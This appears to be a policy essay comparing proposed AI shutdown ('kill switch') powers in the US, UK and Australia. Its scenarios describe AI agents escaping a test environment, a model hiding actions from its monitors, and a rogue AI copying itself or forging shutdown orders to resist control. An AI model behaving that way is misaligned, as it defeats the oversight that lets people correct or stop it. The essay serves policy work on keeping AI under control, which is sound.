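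The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats control. Lieu and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal for overseeing advanced AI, have disagreed over how far federal rules should override state ones.

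### Three cases for the bill

The bill would probably not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a structured test, because it excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless cites the OpenAI escape as a reason for the bill and states that the bill addresses the problems the escape caused. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were still trying to pass their test while they were inside Hugging Face.

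The revenue condition may be a second obstacle. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would leave out an unreleased model. The wording also supports a broader reading, in which a company qualifies through the products it sells and the government may then act on any expensive model it runs. Under the narrow reading, a model released in November 2026 could not meet the revenue condition until 2027, because it would have earned nothing in 2025, and its developer might have replaced it by then. The bill's sponsors cannot have intended so large a gap. Under either reading, a laboratory that trained a powerful model and sold nothing would be exempt.

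If copies of an open-weight model spread across hijacked machines, a shutdown order would go to the developer, who cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The bill gives the secretary no power over the owners of those machines or their internet providers. A cloud company might be covered if it sold access to an expensive model itself, but the bill would then apply to the company's own service, not to an intruder's copy in a customer's account. CISA must consider how developers release their weights when it writes the definitions. If it applied the shutdown requirement strictly to open models, their developers could never comply, and the rule would effectively ban releasing such models.

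Suppose a hosted model that hospitals rely on starts to hide its actions from its monitors. The bill clearly covers this case if the company meets the revenue condition, because the model runs on computers the company controls. But a complete shutdown could endanger patients. If thousands of doctors use the model to summarize records and check drug doses, they would have to do both by hand within minutes. The secretary could instead order the company to turn off the model's internet access and let it continue answering questions, or to move the hospitals to an earlier version.

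When CISA writes rules about what companies must be able to do, it has to consider milder measures like these and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders omits that duty and requires only a proportionate response, so protection for hospitals would depend on how the secretary interpreted "proportionate" at the time.

Congress could fix the first case by ending the testing exclusion once a model gets outside its test environment. The second case would require a different kind of law, one that applies to the owners of the machines.

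### Britain's cybersecurity bill

In a February debate published on TheyWorkForYou as *Clause 43* (2026), the junior minister Kanishka Narayan explained the main emergency power in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A secretary of state could direct a regulated company to act if someone had compromised its systems, or threatened to, in a way that put national security at risk. The direction would have to be "necessary and proportionate". It could require the company to disable equipment, and the list of possible requirements is open-ended, so it could probably include a shutdown. Narayan gave the example of ordering an energy company to remove a hostile state's hackers from its network.

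Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, accepted that ministers should have the power but objected to the secrecy. Ministers would show their directions to Parliament unless doing so would harm national security. Spencer pointed out that Parliament might then never learn of a direction, and wanted ministers to report each one to the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. Narayan answered that ordinary parliamentary scrutiny was enough. That answer is weak because members can't scrutinize a direction they don't know about.

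In September, the government proposed widening the power, in amendments published in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Ministers could name more companies whose work they considered essential to the economy or to daily life. In an urgent case they could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it. Another amendment would let ministers order a company to stop using a supplier's product that endangered national security. For example, a minister could order a British power company to disconnect a dangerous AI model hosted in another country, even if the minister could not give orders to the model's developer.

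These powers might still not cover a rogue AI that a customer had legitimately started in a British data center. If the AI then attacked a waterworks, the data center itself might be working normally. If the AI had instead broken in, the operator's systems would be compromised, and a minister could act. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more specific power, set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs signed the proposal, including Conservatives. It would let ministers order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system in one, if the AI had contributed to a breach of regulated networks that posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

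Sobel's proposal requires more preparation than the American bill. Data centers would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure channels for receiving an order, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If an operator broke the rules, officials could close the building or turn off its systems themselves, as in Australia, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation. But the proposal covers only AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so, like the American bill, it would probably miss an unreleased model that escaped from a test.

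Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers such as a kill switch, Kelly (2026) reported on September 7 in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused within days. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or other countries developed the same thing. This is a good argument about models hosted abroad, but it is less convincing about copies running in British data centers, which no other government can lawfully switch off.

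The government has since taken the risk more seriously, but it has not changed its answer on shutdowns. On October 12 it announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would consider how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight, and how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are also working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

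A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. As described, the amendment would give ministers more power to find out about a dangerous AI than to stop it.

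The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Lords defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the bill returns to the Lords on December 7 (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

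The table applies the three cases to the laws and proposals that could reach beyond the power grid.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Sobel's proposal (UK) | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model escapes a test | Probably not, because of the testing exclusion | Probably not, because few people can use the model | Only if it seriously affects Australian critical infrastructure; the order goes to an owner in Australia |
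| Open-weight copies on hijacked machines | No; the developer cannot switch them off | Perhaps, for copies in UK data centers; not for home computers | Partly; owners in covered sectors, but not households |
| Hosted model that hospitals rely on | Yes, if the company meets the revenue condition | Yes, if it runs in a UK data center and the risk is catastrophic | Perhaps, if the incident threatens serious national harm |

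### The case for a clear power to order shutdowns

A company can usually switch off its own AI without an order, as OpenAI did. An order matters when the company disagrees about the danger, or agrees but fears how its customers will react. A data-center operator that disconnects 200 businesses to stop one rogue AI could be sued by all of them. A government order would give it a defense, particularly if the law protected companies that obeyed in good faith, as Australia's does. The American bill contains no such protection.

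A government that lacks a law for ordering shutdowns may also stretch one written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after learning of a way around one model's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported. The department lifted the controls later that month. Under a law written for shutdowns, officials might have asked Anthropic to disable only the risky ability.

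Even a clear shutdown power might be slow to use, because the secretary cannot act on an incident that nobody has noticed, and the American bill gives companies 15 days to report. An AI that doubled its copies every 12 hours could in theory double 30 times in that time. CISA could learn of an attack sooner from a victim, but the victim may not know whose AI is responsible. Hugging Face, for example, did not. A much shorter deadline for a first, brief warning would make the shutdown power more useful. The British bill would require an initial notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours.

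### Mistakes, abuse and a target for attackers

Officials will sometimes order a shutdown when there is no emergency. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on how long the order lasts. Suppose switching off a widely used model costs the economy $10 million an hour, and a real rogue AI would do $10 billion in damage that the shutdown would prevent. A one-hour pause is worth ordering if the chance of a real emergency is more than 0.1 percent. A week-long pause costs about $1.7 billion, so the chance would have to be above about 17 percent. Officials could therefore reasonably order a short pause on weak evidence and demand much better evidence to extend it. An order with no expiry date, as in the American bill, does not push anyone to look for that evidence.

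A government could also misuse the power deliberately. An official who can shut down a company's main product might use that power as leverage in a dispute over a contract or over the model's answers to voters. The American bill makes such misuse easier than necessary, because three of its four kinds of incident require no harm, and advanced models quite often behave in ways their developers did not intend. An administration that searched for a covered incident could probably find one at any large AI company.

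A flexible definition of an emergency can let the state use a short-term power for much longer than intended. In May 2025 the US Energy Department used another part of the Federal Power Act, section 202(c), to order a Michigan coal plant to stay open, about a week before its owner planned to close it. The department cited a risk of power shortages. Congress meant the power for short emergencies, but the department has renewed the order more than once, keeping the plant open long after its planned closing date. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order in court, arguing that there was no emergency.

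The shutdown system could become a target. Someone who forged an order, or took over the channel that carries it, could turn off a model that thousands of hospitals use without hacking any of the hospitals. The rogue AI might try this too, to disable the tools defenders were using against it. In the British debate, the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked whether ministers could make an energy company remove hidden kill switches that a foreign state could trigger in a wind farm. Narayan thought they broadly could. A compulsory switch in every data center would create a similar weakness unless its designers guarded against it.

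None of the laws or bills requires a shutdown control in a government office, which reduces this danger. The company carries out the shutdown, so its staff can first call a known number to confirm that the order is real, which might take five minutes. A shutdown could also require approval from two employees, so that an intruder with one stolen password could not start it. Australia's last-resort power offers less of this protection because government staff operate the equipment themselves.

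Graduated measures partly address concerns about mistakes and about hospitals, because officials can reverse them quickly. But an AI that is resisting control may use the extra time to copy itself elsewhere. Milder steps suit a model that is still confined to its developer's computers. Once copies have started to leave, a few hours' delay could do more harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

Prior approval by a judge would be the strongest protection against abuse. The FBI already needs a warrant to clean hijacked routers, and a judge on call could decide an urgent application within hours. The judge would have to rely mostly on the government's account of a technical subject, perhaps before hearing from the company. Even so, officials who must put their reasons in a sworn statement have less room to invent an emergency. For the few cases that cannot wait, Congress could adapt the law on foreign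 intelligence surveillance, which lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance before going to a court, provided the government applies to one within seven days. A shutdown order could similarly take effect immediately and lapse after 48 hours unless a judge confirmed it.

The case for a shutdown power is good if the power has those limits. It is considerably weaker for the American bill as introduced, which lets the official who gave the order conduct the first review. Giving the power to several officials, as Australia does when its agency intervenes, is a useful addition but a poor substitute for a court, because ministers in the same government usually share political interests.

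**Drills** address the risk that an untested shutdown switch will not work. An AI company might find that its model also runs at three cloud providers that never received the order, or that the employee who can approve a shutdown is on a plane. Sobel's proposal would require regular exercises, and Australia can already order the owners of its most important systems to hold them. The American bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down but does not explicitly require them to practice. A drill could also switch off one hospital's access for an hour, on a quiet day and with an earlier version of the model ready, to test whether staff can still check a drug dose by hand.
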